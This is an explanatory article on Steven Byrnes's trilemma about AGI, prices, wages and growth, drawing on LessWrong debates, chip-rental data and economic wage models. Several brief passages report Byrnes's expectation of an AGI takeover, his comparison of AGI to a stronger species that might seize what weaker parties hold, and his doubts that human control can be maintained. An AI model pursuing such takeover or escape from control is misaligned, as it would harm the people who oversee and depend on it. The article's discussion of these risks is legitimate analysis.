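# Steven Byrnes's trilemma on economics and artificial general intelligence

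## The post and the three principles it sets against each other

Steven Byrnes's trilemma is an argument about prices, wages and growth in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do on its own what capable people can do. It concerns three principles that economists draw from long experience: additional workers do not make labor worthless, manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them, and the world economy does not grow by more than 100% a year. Byrnes argues that nobody can consistently hold all three once AGI exists.

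Byrnes is an AI safety researcher in Boston and a research fellow at Astera. He trained as a physicist and works mainly on the algorithms of the brain. He published the argument on 13 January 2025 in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

Byrnes was responding to a blog post published four days earlier, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, in which Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argued that human work would keep its value even if AI could do every task people now do. Tabarrok was answering writers such as Rudolf L, who had claimed on LessWrong that labor-replacing AI would leave people's work with less leverage than ever. The following month, in *What About The Horses?*, a reply to critics, Tabarrok (2025) reported that one of the most common responses was to ask why people would fare better than horses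 did after engines arrived.

It seemed to Byrnes that the two sides of this dispute were talking past each other. One side reasoned about AGI the way economists reason about workers, and the other the way they reason about manufactured goods. Each side relied on a well-supported principle but did not address the other's.

### Supply, demand and the three principles

The argument relies mostly on demand and supply curves. A demand curve shows how much of something buyers want at each price, and it slopes down because people buy less when the price is high. A supply curve shows how much sellers offer at each price, and it slopes up. The market price is where the curves cross. A whole curve can also move. If a city's population doubles, its people want more bread at every price, so the demand curve for bread shifts to the right. If bakers build more ovens, the supply curve shifts to the right.

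In the comments under the post, Byrnes used socks to show how a shift in demand can cause a shift in supply. If demand for socks quadruples overnight, socks become expensive for some weeks or months, because nobody can build a factory in a day. But the high price makes new factories profitable, so manufacturers build them and the supply curve shifts right. Because there is plenty of cotton, socks end up costing about what they did before.

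Principle A applies similar reasoning to labor, with the roles of supply and demand reversed. When a population grows, the supply of workers grows first, and wages may dip for a while because the demand curve for labor slopes down. Over time, people find new productive things to do, and demand for labor grows too. Economists call the opposite belief, that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, the "lump of labor" fallacy. Byrnes adds that the value of labor tends, if anything, to rise with population, and cites the economic growth that dense cities generate.

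The long-run record supports this. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion now, yet average income is more than ten times higher. Workers in large, dense cities usually earn more than similar workers elsewhere, despite having far more competitors nearby. In 1980, a wave of Cuban migrants enlarged Miami's workforce by about 7% within months, and the economist David Card found almost no effect on the wages of the workers already there. The economist George Borjas later looked at men without a high-school diploma and reported a steep fall in their pay. The short-run effect is still disputed, but Principle A allows for a short-run fall in wages.

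New people are customers as well as workers, so population growth adds directly to demand. It is unclear whether AGI would do the same. The evidence for Principle A also gives no way to predict what the new work will be. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, a speaker complained that nobody really tracks which jobs the economy is creating or destroying, and that O*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation, is rarely updated and of very low quality. Confidence in Principle A comes much more from repeated past outcomes than from a detailed understanding of where new jobs come from.

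Principle B concerns manufactured goods. When demand for a product rises, the price may rise at first, as it did with the socks. Then producers expand, and the price per unit ends up lower than before, because large factories are more efficient and because firms learn and do research. The usual way to write this down is the experience curve:

cost of the latest unit = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

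Cumulative output is the number of units that producers have ever made, and b measures how fast they learn. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is about 0.32, this factor is 0.8, a 20% drop per doubling. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original.

A 20% fall is realistic. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about that much each time the number built doubled. Solar panels have followed a similar curve since the 1970s, and their inflation-adjusted price has dropped from roughly $100 per watt to well under a dollar.

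The curve's formula does not include time. A young industry may double its cumulative output every year, while a mature one may need decades to double it once. How quickly AGI would get cheaper therefore depends on how quickly producers could build it, as well as on the curve.

The regularity is weaker than the formula implies. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, so part of the link between output and cost exists because lower costs raise output. Some products have also become more expensive as output grew, as nuclear reactors did in the United States. A commenter on LessWrong thought the name misleading, since producers can meet higher demand without learning anything. If demand for candy doubles, a firm can build a second candy factory identical to the first. The correction is fair, and it separates two claims within Principle B. Copying factories is enough to bring the price back down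 to its old level, at least while inputs stay plentiful, but lowering it further takes economies of scale, learning or research.

Early commenters helped shape the present wording, in which Principle A is about shifts in demand and Principle B is about shifts in supply. One reader pointed out that the movement of the curves mattered, rather than their slopes. Byrnes revised the text to make this explicit and added a short list of the ways the two curves could shift right relative to each other. He also changed "implies" to "would imply" in a sentence about human wages, after another reader thought he was endorsing Principle A when he was only working out its consequences.

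Principle C is about the growth of the world economy. Byrnes states it as the reaction he expects from an economist who hears a forecast of sustained growth far above 100% a year: "What are you, nuts??" Such growth would be far outside the historical record. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Growth was around 6% in the best years of the 1960s and early 1970s, and well below 1% before 1800. Even China, the most famous case of rapid growth in a large country, averaged about 10% a year for three decades. At 100% a year, the world economy would double annually and be about a thousand times its original size after ten years.

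Principles A and B each come with a mechanism: people look for profitable uses of available workers, and firms look for profitable ways to meet demand. Principle C, as Byrnes states it, summarizes past growth rates without giving a mechanism, so it is the easiest of the three to give up if something new enters the economy. Economists can still give reasons why growth should stay slow, and those reasons need a separate answer.

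### Why AGI falls under both A and B

Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do, without supervision, the kinds of things ambitious human adults do. His examples include founding and running companies, doing research and development, learning new skills, working in teams, and operating an unfamiliar robot skillfully after a few hours of practice. This definition excludes a chatbot that only answers questions well and a program that does only one job, even if it does that job better than any person.

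On 21 August 2025, Byrnes published a second post on the subject, *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, which he had first written for a general audience on X. He said that AGI in his sense did not yet exist, since a language model asked to found a company and run it for years would fail. He was more than 99% confident that someone would eventually build it, and about 90% confident that this would happen in his lifetime. His argument does not depend on whether AGI develops from today's language models, and he expects that it will not.

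Byrnes's first complaint in the second post is about the words "labor" and "capital". Economists ordinarily divide the inputs to production between the two. In *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, a conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2026), the economist Anton Korinek made the usual division, counting workers as labor and everything else, including AI and robots, as capital. Byrnes objects that the word "capital" leads people to expect something like an injection-molding machine, which sits idle until somebody uses it. AGI, by his definition, can look for work, start a rival firm or learn another trade.

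He makes a related point about how new technology spreads. People who think of AI as ordinary technology expect engineers to spend years adapting it to each workplace, while others expect future AIs to do that adapting. Byrnes thinks most of it won't be needed. Eight billion people share essentially one brain design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design can just learn it. He expects a single AGI design to be able to learn different kinds of work in the same way.

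AGI also differs from ordinary labor in how its supply could grow. Raising and educating a worker takes about two decades, whereas factories can produce more chips and robots, and software can be copied. So AGI would resemble labor in the range of things it could find to do, but its numbers could grow like those of a manufactured good.

In reply to a commenter who thought no one could learn anything about AGI from Principle A, Byrnes compared AGIs with hammers. If a trillion hammers appeared in his town, people would have to dispose of them, and a hammer would be worth almost nothing. But a trillion AGIs could keep looking for new projects. He argued that economists who classify AGI as "capital" tend to treat it like the hammers, as something the world needs only a limited amount of.

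Some economists agree with Byrnes, including Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics, who called the point about labor and capital "spot on". Growiec said that many of his colleagues tacitly assume that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. He prefers to divide production into "hardware", which does physical work, and "software", which processes information, whether in a brain or a computer. Human and AI programmers both count as software under this division.

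Other readers thought Byrnes had the wrong diagnosis. One argued that economists do distinguish AGI from machine tools but do not expect AI to become capable of founding companies or launching coups. The same reader noted that Tyler Cowen, one of the economists Byrnes criticized, had written that AI was partly an increase in labor, partly in capital and partly in productivity. Byrnes answered that he had no quarrel with economists who doubt that AGI will arrive within some period, provided they say so. He was criticizing those who had never considered it as a possibility.

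The objection has some force against Byrnes's claim about what economics training does to people, which he supports with examples and personal experience rather than a survey. It is weaker against the trilemma. Korinek's division works for determining who gets paid. If a company owns an AGI and rents it out, the rent goes to the company, as it would for a truck. But the label "capital" is little help in working out what happens to the price when there are a million times more AGIs, because that depends on how they behave.

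### The assumptions, and the outcome Byrnes expects

In asking his question about prices, Byrnes explicitly assumes free markets, the rule of law, and no AGI that takes over and wipes out humanity. He calls these assumptions "highly dubious". He mainly expects an AGI takeover, which would make the discussion of prices and wages more or less moot. He wrote the post anyway because he thinks people who are going to argue about the economics should get it right.

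In the last of the four points in his second post, Byrnes explains why he thinks economists tend to skip this problem. Introductory economics correctly teaches that two parties do better by trading than by keeping to themselves, but it leaves out a third option, in which the stronger party kills the weaker one and takes what it has. Sometimes the stronger party gains the most this way. Byrnes describes AGI as something like a new intelligent species, eventually faster, more numerous and better coordinated than people, and says anyone who has read about colonialism would want to know its motives and who held the hard power. He thinks students who learn to class AGI with injection-molding machines stop asking these questions.

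This is too harsh as a description of the whole discipline, because Jack Hirshleifer and other economists built formal models of conflict in which parties choose between producing goods and seizing them. Byrnes is more accurate about introductory courses, which mostly cover exchange and in which property rights are usually assumed to be secure.

Byrnes still had doubts about human control of AI in July 2026, when he wrote in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* that maintaining it would be an unprecedented global challenge, if it is possible at all. The trilemma therefore describes a future he thinks unlikely, in which AGI arrives and property, contracts and people all survive.

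In that future, Principle A implies that AGI stays expensive, because there is always more valuable work for it, and Principle B implies that it becomes cheap, because factories keep making more of it. Byrnes's view is that the two pressures together would leave the market with no resting point and drive extremely fast growth. The trilemma follows:

Someone who accepts A and B must expect the world economy to grow by far more than 100% a year, and so must reject C. Accepting A and C means rejecting B for AGI and expecting something to stop producers from making ever more of it at ever lower cost. Accepting B and C means rejecting A and expecting that AGI, unlike human workers so far, will eventually run out of valuable things to do.

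## Would AGI be expensive or cheap?

Byrnes brings the principles into conflict by asking what happens to the price of chips, electricity and remotely operated robots once AGI exists. A firm would have to buy or rent all three to put an AGI to work, so their combined price is in effect the AGI's wage.

### Two predictions and a race

Under Principle A, the price stays high because each additional AGI finds something valuable to do, and firms bid for the chips to run it. Byrnes would switch off a hammer-making machine after the first trillion hammers, even if it cost nothing to run, but he sees no similar stopping point for AGIs. If they ran out of room on Earth, they could build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures around the sun that would collect its energy.

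Under Principle B, the price falls as factories make more chips and robots. In a footnote to *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes guesses that the computing and electricity for a superhuman AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour at early 2025 prices, and less as production grew. He bases this on how much calculation a human brain does. The guess excludes the cost of robots and depends on algorithms being roughly as efficient as the brain.

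The ten cents is a cost, and the price to buyers may be far higher. One commenter argued that no company would hire even a very productive worker if the same money spent on AI earned ten times as much. Byrnes replied with a story about a witch whose spell destroys 99.9999999% of the world's chips and lets manufacturers make only one new chip a day. However good the algorithms were, buyers would bid the price of computing up to the most that anyone could earn with it. AI would then be expensive, and the company might well hire the worker. The commenter had assumed that AI would be cheap, and later withdrew most of the objection. Byrnes also expects the price of AI to end up low, but he thinks that anyone who wants to persuade a believer in Principle A has to argue for that assumption.

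The price of AGI at any time depends on whether supply or demand has grown faster. When AGI is expensive, manufacturers can make a large profit by building more of it, which moves the supply curve quickly to the right. When it is cheap, AGIs can make a large profit by finding new uses for more AGI, which moves the demand curve quickly to the right. At prices in between, both curves move. Byrnes told one reader that neither new jobs nor new chips appear instantly, so anyone forecasting the price has to explain which will take longer.

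Byrnes gives no numbers, but a toy model, which is not his, shows how this works. Let Q be the quantity of AGI in use and P its price, and let D and S measure the strength of demand and supply:

demand: P = D/√Q

supply: P = √Q/S

A higher D means buyers will pay more for any given quantity, and a higher S means producers will accept less. Both equations hold in the market, so D/√Q = √Q/S, which gives Q = D × S and P = √(D/S).

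| | D | S | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Supply moves further | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Demand moves further | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1.41 |
| Both move equally | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |

The quantity grows eightfold or ninefold in every case, while the price falls by 29%, rises by 41% or stays the same. Someone who knows only that both curves will shift far to the right can predict much more AGI, but not whether its price will rise or fall.

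The toy model treats D and S as fixed, but it is important to Byrnes's argument that real AGIs could raise both by inventing new products and building factories. The longest dispute in the comments is about whether that process would ever stop.

### Whether the market has an equilibrium

In his August 2025 post, Byrnes asked for the equilibrium price of AGI, then said this was a trick question because no equilibrium exists. A commenter objected that at any moment sellers can raise the price until buyers stop buying, so the market for AGI clears like any other. Economists are also used to equilibria that move over time.

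Byrnes was using the word differently. He had explained under the first post that by "equilibration" he meant any process coming to rest, and offered to change the wording if economists used the term otherwise. In his sock example, the market is out of equilibrium while there is unexploited profit in building sock factories, and it comes to rest once manufacturers have built them.

Byrnes argued that this pressure would never go away for AGI. If chip makers could not expand at all, AGIs would keep finding uses for the existing chips until the demand curve settled. If demand then stayed fixed and chip makers could expand, they would respond to the high price, and the supply curve would settle further to the right. But more chips mean more AGIs looking for opportunities, so demand would rise again. He expects the two curves to push each other outward until solar cells and factories cover the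 surface of the Earth.

The commenter is right about the vocabulary. Even the toy model has a market price at every step, and that price can stay constant during endless expansion. If D and S both grow by 50% a year, the quantity grows by 125% a year and the price never changes. Economists call this general kind of steady expansion balanced growth. In a model of AGI by the economist Pascual Restrepo, the price of compute settles at a constant.

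Byrnes's argument depends on a lasting gap between what one more AGI can earn and what it costs to make. Principle A keeps the earnings up, and Principle B keeps the cost down. The price can lie anywhere between the two. Manufacturers make most of the profit if the price is close to the earnings, and users do if it is close to the cost, but either way somebody gains by expanding. Put this way, the argument does not require the claim that the market has no equilibrium, but it does require both principles to keep holding at a scale far beyond anything in the historical record.

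### Units, separate markets and buyers

Another commenter asked what units "high" and "low" prices referred to, and suggested three. Principle A concerns a chip's price as a share of the value it can generate, and this share rises until the price roughly equals the value. Principle B concerns the chip's price as a share of the whole economy, which falls as manufacturers make more chips. The chip's price in dollars, tons of rice or houses in Berkeley depends on too many details for any general principle to determine it.

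A chip that rents for $9 an hour and earns its user $10 is expensive for what it does. If the world has a trillion such chips, each is also a negligible part of the economy. As the commenter pointed out, the two predictions contradict each other only if the value one ambitious adult can generate stays a roughly constant share of world output.

This is a good objection to the way Byrnes states the puzzle, since his post never names a unit, but it weakens his conclusion less. The incentive to build another AGI depends on the gap between its earnings and its cost, and that incentive is the same whether we measure both in dollars or in rice.

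Byrnes also writes as if there were a single market for AGI. Another reader expected demand to outpace supply in some kinds of work and supply to outpace demand in others. An average price could then be misleading. Average hourly earnings in the United States jumped in 2020 largely because low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. A change in the mix of work that AIs do could likewise move the average price of AI labor without any individual price changing.

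Robots are more likely than chips to have separate markets for different uses. The owner of a chip can use it for legal research one day and chemistry the next, so an hour on it should cost about the same for both, whereas a surgical robot cannot dig a foundation. If robots turned out to be much harder to make than chips, thinking could become very cheap while physical work stayed expensive.

There might also be no public market to observe. One commenter doubted that a strongly superintelligent AI would have any reason to keep trading with people at prices they could follow. It might instead allocate chips internally, as a large company assigns its staff. Byrnes's assumption that AGI does not take over rules out the most extreme version of this, but a company that owned both the AGIs and the chip factories could still keep most of its chips for itself.

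The hardest objection is about who would buy everything. New human workers spend their wages, which is partly why population growth has not made labor worthless. A commenter on the August post invoked Say's Law, the idea that people pay for one product with what they earn by making others, and asked where the extra demand and the resources to meet it would come from. Byrnes answered that when a human population grows, people want and produce more of nearly everything, most of it gets cheaper, and nobody is puzzled. He offered to take any explanation of how that fits with Say's Law and replace "humans" with "AGIs".

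The next reply was that humans consume things for their own sake, and it was unclear how an AI would. Byrnes pointed to people whose main desires are not for consumer goods. As he tells it, Jeff Bezos founded Amazon to pay for a childhood dream of building rockets, and now puts about $2 billion a year into the rocket company Blue Origin. The economy would not collapse if everyone spent their spare money on rockets instead of films and fast cars. Programmers could also give AGIs ambitious aims, such as curing cancer or building quantum computers.

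His critic accepted the example for people who spend their own money and expect no return. But if every large listed company announced it was putting all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would have to revalue everything they held, and the result would look like a crash. So it matters whether AIs would spend according to their own preferences or their owners'. Byrnes considered this an accounting question. When slavery was legal, he said, food for enslaved farm workers presumably counted as an input, like gasoline for a tractor. If a landowner kept the same system under another legal name, the same meals would count as consumption and GDP would jump, although nothing real had changed.

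Byrnes is right that AGIs could physically go on building chips and robots whoever counts as the consumer, but prices depend on who has money to spend. He assumes that property rights survive, so unless the law lets AGIs own things, an AGI's earnings belong to a person or a company. Demand for more AGI then comes from owners, who either consume the proceeds or reinvest them. The Bezos example works better for these owners than for the AGIs, since a rich person's ambitions can be far larger than their appetite for films and cars. But if the owners eventually had all they wanted, Principle A would fail for AGI, because nobody would be willing to pay for the many things AGIs could still do.

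### What prices have done so far

AGI in Byrnes's sense has no price yet, but chips, electricity and today's weaker AI do. The best-documented chip price is the hourly rental price of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many companies use to train and run AI models. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) reported that one index of this price fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Most people in the industry expected the price to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its newer Blackwell chips, which do the same work at a lower price.

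Instead, rents went up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. In mid-October the rent was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These measures cover different contracts, so they do not form a single series. But providers also raised their list prices. IntuitionLabs (2026) found that Amazon's rate for prepaid blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October.

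Other inputs also became more expensive. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for two common types of memory chip were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Fortune (2026) explained that chip makers often produce AI chips and ordinary chips on the same lines, and that they have been switching those lines to the more profitable AI chips, which creates shortages of ordinary ones. In PJM, the electricity grid that serves Virginia's many data centers and all or part of twelve other states, power plants receive a payment for promising to be available. That payment rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $329 for the year beginning in June 2026. Data centers were one cause, along with the closure of old plants and changes to the auction rules.

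The price of a given amount of AI work, by contrast, has fallen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Better algorithms and better hardware each account for part of this. SemiAnalysis estimated that Blackwell chips in 2026 handled up to 30 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) per second as the previous generation did a year earlier. So a chip-hour became more expensive while a given amount of work became much cheaper, which illustrates the commenter's point about units.

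At $2.74 an hour, one H100 would have to run at least 28 AGIs at once to bring the cost of each below Byrnes's ten cents an hour. But if the first AGI needed a whole H100 and its cost then fell ninefold a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's range for language models, it would cost about three cents an hour after two years. Nobody knows whether AGI would get cheaper as fast as language models have.

One reader of Byrnes's post thought the puzzle would disappear with time, because two-year-old AI will be cheap and the newest AI will be expensive, as has happened with most technology. Advertised rents for chips seem to fit this pattern. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, reported that the median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The rise is partly due to the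 newest group now including chips that were not on sale in 2024. The H100 fits the pattern less well, because it became more expensive in 2026, when it was four years old and better chips were available. Customers will pay more even for old hardware when computing is scarce enough.

Supply was growing while this happened. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It also found that the computing power of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

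Chips became more plentiful both in the year to mid-2025 and in 2026, but rents fell in the first period and rose in the second. In the toy model, supply shifted more than demand when rents fell, and demand shifted more when they rose. These opposite results within two years support Byrnes's view that neither principle alone can predict the price. There are also signs of the gap he describes between value and cost. SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. The firm sells research on this industry and uses the tools heavily, so its estimate may be too high.

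Today's market is still only a partial test, mainly because today's AI falls short of Byrnes's definition. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six leading models reached the standard expected of an employee when researchers tried them on their own organization's work in November 2026. People still find most of the new uses for AI, and some of the money they spend on it comes from investors betting on future profits. Principle A, applied to AGI, concerns AGIs that find their own work and pay for their chips from their earnings.

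The supply side differs just as much. Human engineers and construction crews take years to build a chip factory, and input shortages can delay them further. AGIs with capable robots might build one much faster, which would favor low prices, but they might also find new uses for its chips much faster. The record of 2025 and 2026 contains almost nothing about robots, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

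## What would happen to human wages

Byrnes's *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* is mainly about the price of AGI and mentions human wages only in two asides. If AGI stays expensive, as Principle A implies, people keep a well-paid niche. If it becomes cheap, as Principle B implies, people have to compete with it and cannot earn enough to eat. When a commenter asked whether a few jobs might pay well while the rest paid too little to live on, Byrnes acknowledged that predicting wages from AGI's price requires the additional assumption that AGI can substitute for people. Cheap nails, for example, do not lower a carpenter's pay, but cheap robots that can do the carpenter's work might.

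If the assumption holds, wages could fall to the hourly cost of an AGI, which Byrnes guesses would be well under $0.10. The guess fits his post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, where he called 10^14 operations per second a very conservative upper bound on what an AGI would need. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do about that many. It cost about $1,600 at launch and draws up to 450 watts. Over five years of nonstop use, with electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about eight cents an hour. A commenter objected that the card reaches this speed only in dense matrix multiplication, whereas brain activity is sparse. But even if an AGI needed ten times as much hardware, it would cost less than a dollar an hour, far below typical wages in rich countries.

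### Bob, Carl and the seven-year-old

To explain why Principle A predicts good wages for people, Byrnes imagined a top-percentile employee called Bob, whose roommate Alice is better than him in every way. Bob still gets a well-paid job, because the local economy can use more than one employee. A commenter accepted this but expected people to be more like Carl, a bottom-percentile worker who struggles to find any job even today. The commenter also imagined an economy with a hundred AIs for every person, in which unemployment was only 1% but every human was unemployed, and no economic principle rules this out.

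Byrnes thinks people among advanced AIs would be like a moody seven-year-old in today's economy. No office or high-tech factory would hire the child, and many would pay to keep him out because he would mess things up. Even if he could legally found a company, it would never grow beyond a lemonade stand.

Carl produces little, so an employer might still hire him at very low pay, but a child who gets in the way costs the employer money at any wage. Children's work has been useful in other economies, though. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) points out that traditional farming families expected help from children as young as five, who became net contributors well before adulthood. A seven-year-old's work had some value on a farm, though probably less than the cost of raising the child. Whether people's work would have any value in an AGI economy depends partly on whether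 there were still tasks they could do without slowing everything else down.

### Comparative advantage

Tabarrok begins his case for human labor with the claim that workers have received 50 to 60% of output for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost everything people did in 1800. Over that time, the average worker came to compete with far more people who were better at every task, yet low-skilled workers' incomes rose.

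Tabarrok expected AGIs to leave some work to people because of comparative advantage. A professor may be faster on an assembly line than the factory workers, but every hour on the line is an hour not spent teaching. The factory workers give up less by working there, so they get the job. Tabarrok thought AGIs would face similar choices, because time they spent on one task would always be unavailable for another.

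Comparative advantage can leave people with work but very low wages, as an invented example (not Tabarrok's or Byrnes's) shows. Suppose an AGI can do either 100 analyses or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can do one of either. The AGI is better at both, but it gives up ten analyses for each repair, while a person gives up only one, so people do the repairs. Nobody will pay a person more for a repair than an AGI would charge, which is a tenth of the price of an hour of AGI time. People do repairs whatever that price is, but they can earn at most $50 an hour if an hour of AGI time costs $500, and at most one cent if it costs $0.10.

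Comparative advantage determines which jobs people would do, but their pay depends on the price of AGI, and therefore on whether its supply grows faster than demand for it. Barnett (2025) makes the same point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arguing that people can have a comparative advantage in something and still earn too little to buy food.

One cent would buy more if AGI also made everything else cheaper. In the example, an hour of human work always buys a tenth of an AI-hour, and people could live well if that tenth produced plenty of food and housing. In a February 2025 post on full automation and wages, Trammell similarly argued that if a robot could do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, power plants would charge a lot for that kilowatt-hour. This was a response to the common worry that no one would pay people a decent wage for work a robot could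 do with so little electricity. Wages can fall in terms of what they buy only if something else is scarce, such as the land that food grows on.

### Tabarrok's reply about horses

Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something too, yet the number of horses in the United States fell by about 85% between 1910 and 1960. Tabarrok argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses because they were roughly a hundred times better at everything horses did, whereas AI's advantage over people varies more from job to job. If AI can replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, it is not a perfect substitute for people, even though it does both jobs better.

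The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in graduates' relative pay leads employers to use about 2% fewer graduates relative to other workers. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity. Tabarrok cites estimates of just under 2 between high-skilled and low-skilled workers, and argues that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

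In a standard model in which a third of income goes to capital and the capital stock is fixed, more AI labor raises human wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor is below 3. Perfect substitution lowers wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models that case, with each additional unit of AI displacing a fixed amount of labor, and finds that both wages and the rental price of AI fall.

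However, the estimate of just under 2 comes from comparing groups of people, and nobody has measured the elasticity between people and AGI. Byrnes was not persuaded by the argument from imperfect substitution. He said tractors are imperfect substitutes for mules, because mules are better on rough ground and can heal themselves. But he argued that a superintelligent chief executive would not pay a moody seven-year-old more than it would cost to run another copy of itself.

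The history of horses supports Byrnes more than Tabarrok. Railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. Early tractors could plow but could not work among growing crops, and in 1940 more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Engines were imperfect substitutes for horses for decades, until engineers improved them. AI's uneven abilities today may be just as temporary.

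Tabarrok makes two further arguments. The first is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and equipment such as tractors. Farmers still earn a living although food has become much cheaper, because machines let each of them produce far more. AI should speed up invention and attract investment in equipment, which would also make people more productive. The second is that people will own the AIs and spend much of the income from them on things people make. Google made research much easier, and people spend the savings on restaurants and health care, where human work is harder to replace.

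He concedes that none of this guarantees higher wages. People could produce more while the price of what they produced fell even faster. In the worst case he describes, AI's intelligence stalls but robots improve, so machines replace many workers without adding much to technology or income. The argument about equipment also has a gap, because AGIs can drive tractors. If they can use every tool people use, better tools raise their output as well, and people have to compete with them for the tools.

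### Barnett's model

Barnett's January 2025 article, which Epoch AI published, puts that competition into a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labor and capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals labor's marginal product, the extra output from one more worker:

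wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Barnett treats AGI as a perfect substitute for people, so building AGIs increases L. Suppose a = 0.6 and the number of workers, human and artificial, grows tenfold. If nothing else changes, wages fall to 10^(−0.4), or about 40% of their old level. If capital also grows tenfold and b = 0.4, wages return to their old level, because each worker has as much equipment as before. But if b = 0.3, wages end up at 79% of their old level, because the exponents add up to only 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 belongs to land, which does not grow.

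In the short run, wages could fall because AGIs may multiply faster than the equipment they work with. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge task. If labor grew a thousandfold and capital only tenfold, wages would fall to about 16% of their old level even with b = 0.4. But AGIs could also build infrastructure and invent things, and Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years.

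In the long run, he expects limited land and energy to push wages down. Technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more workers mean less land for each, as before the Industrial Revolution. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long then, because people starved and labor became scarcer. AGIs would remove this floor, since they might need less energy than a person for the same work, and computers could occupy land that now grows food.

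The land effect would be slow at first. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put natural resources' share of income at less than 5%. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.35, even a millionfold increase in both labor and capital would only halve wages, and better technology could easily make up for that. But the formula assumes that land's share of income stays constant. If nothing could replace land, its share would rise and wages would fall faster. Trammell and Korinek consider such a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight brings to the Earth's surface.

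Barnett guessed that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His guesses also allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people. The land calculation suggests that the 20-year probability should depend mostly on whether equipment and technology keep up with the number of AGIs. By October 2025, Barnett was writing with Besiroglu and Erdil for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. *Life after work* gives no odds, but says economic theory suggests that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence.

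### Restrepo's model

The following day, Restrepo (2025) published *We Won't be Missed*, with a model in which workers as a group do not lose from AGI. In the model, enough compute can do any kind of work, including physical work, where "compute" also includes energy. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

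Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until automation paid. After that, compute and labor simply add up. Leaving out supplementary work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replicate everything people do, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns A times the compute it would take to replace that worker. Firms would not pay more, since they could use compute instead, and they would not pay less, because a worker saves them that much compute.

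Suppose there are 100 workers, and each worker or unit of compute produces one unit of output. With 100 units of compute, output is 200 and workers receive half of it. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and workers receive 1%. Each worker earns the same amount in both cases, but labor's share of income approaches zero as compute grows. Supplementary jobs would not prevent this, because firms would automate any that paid more than the cost of automating them.

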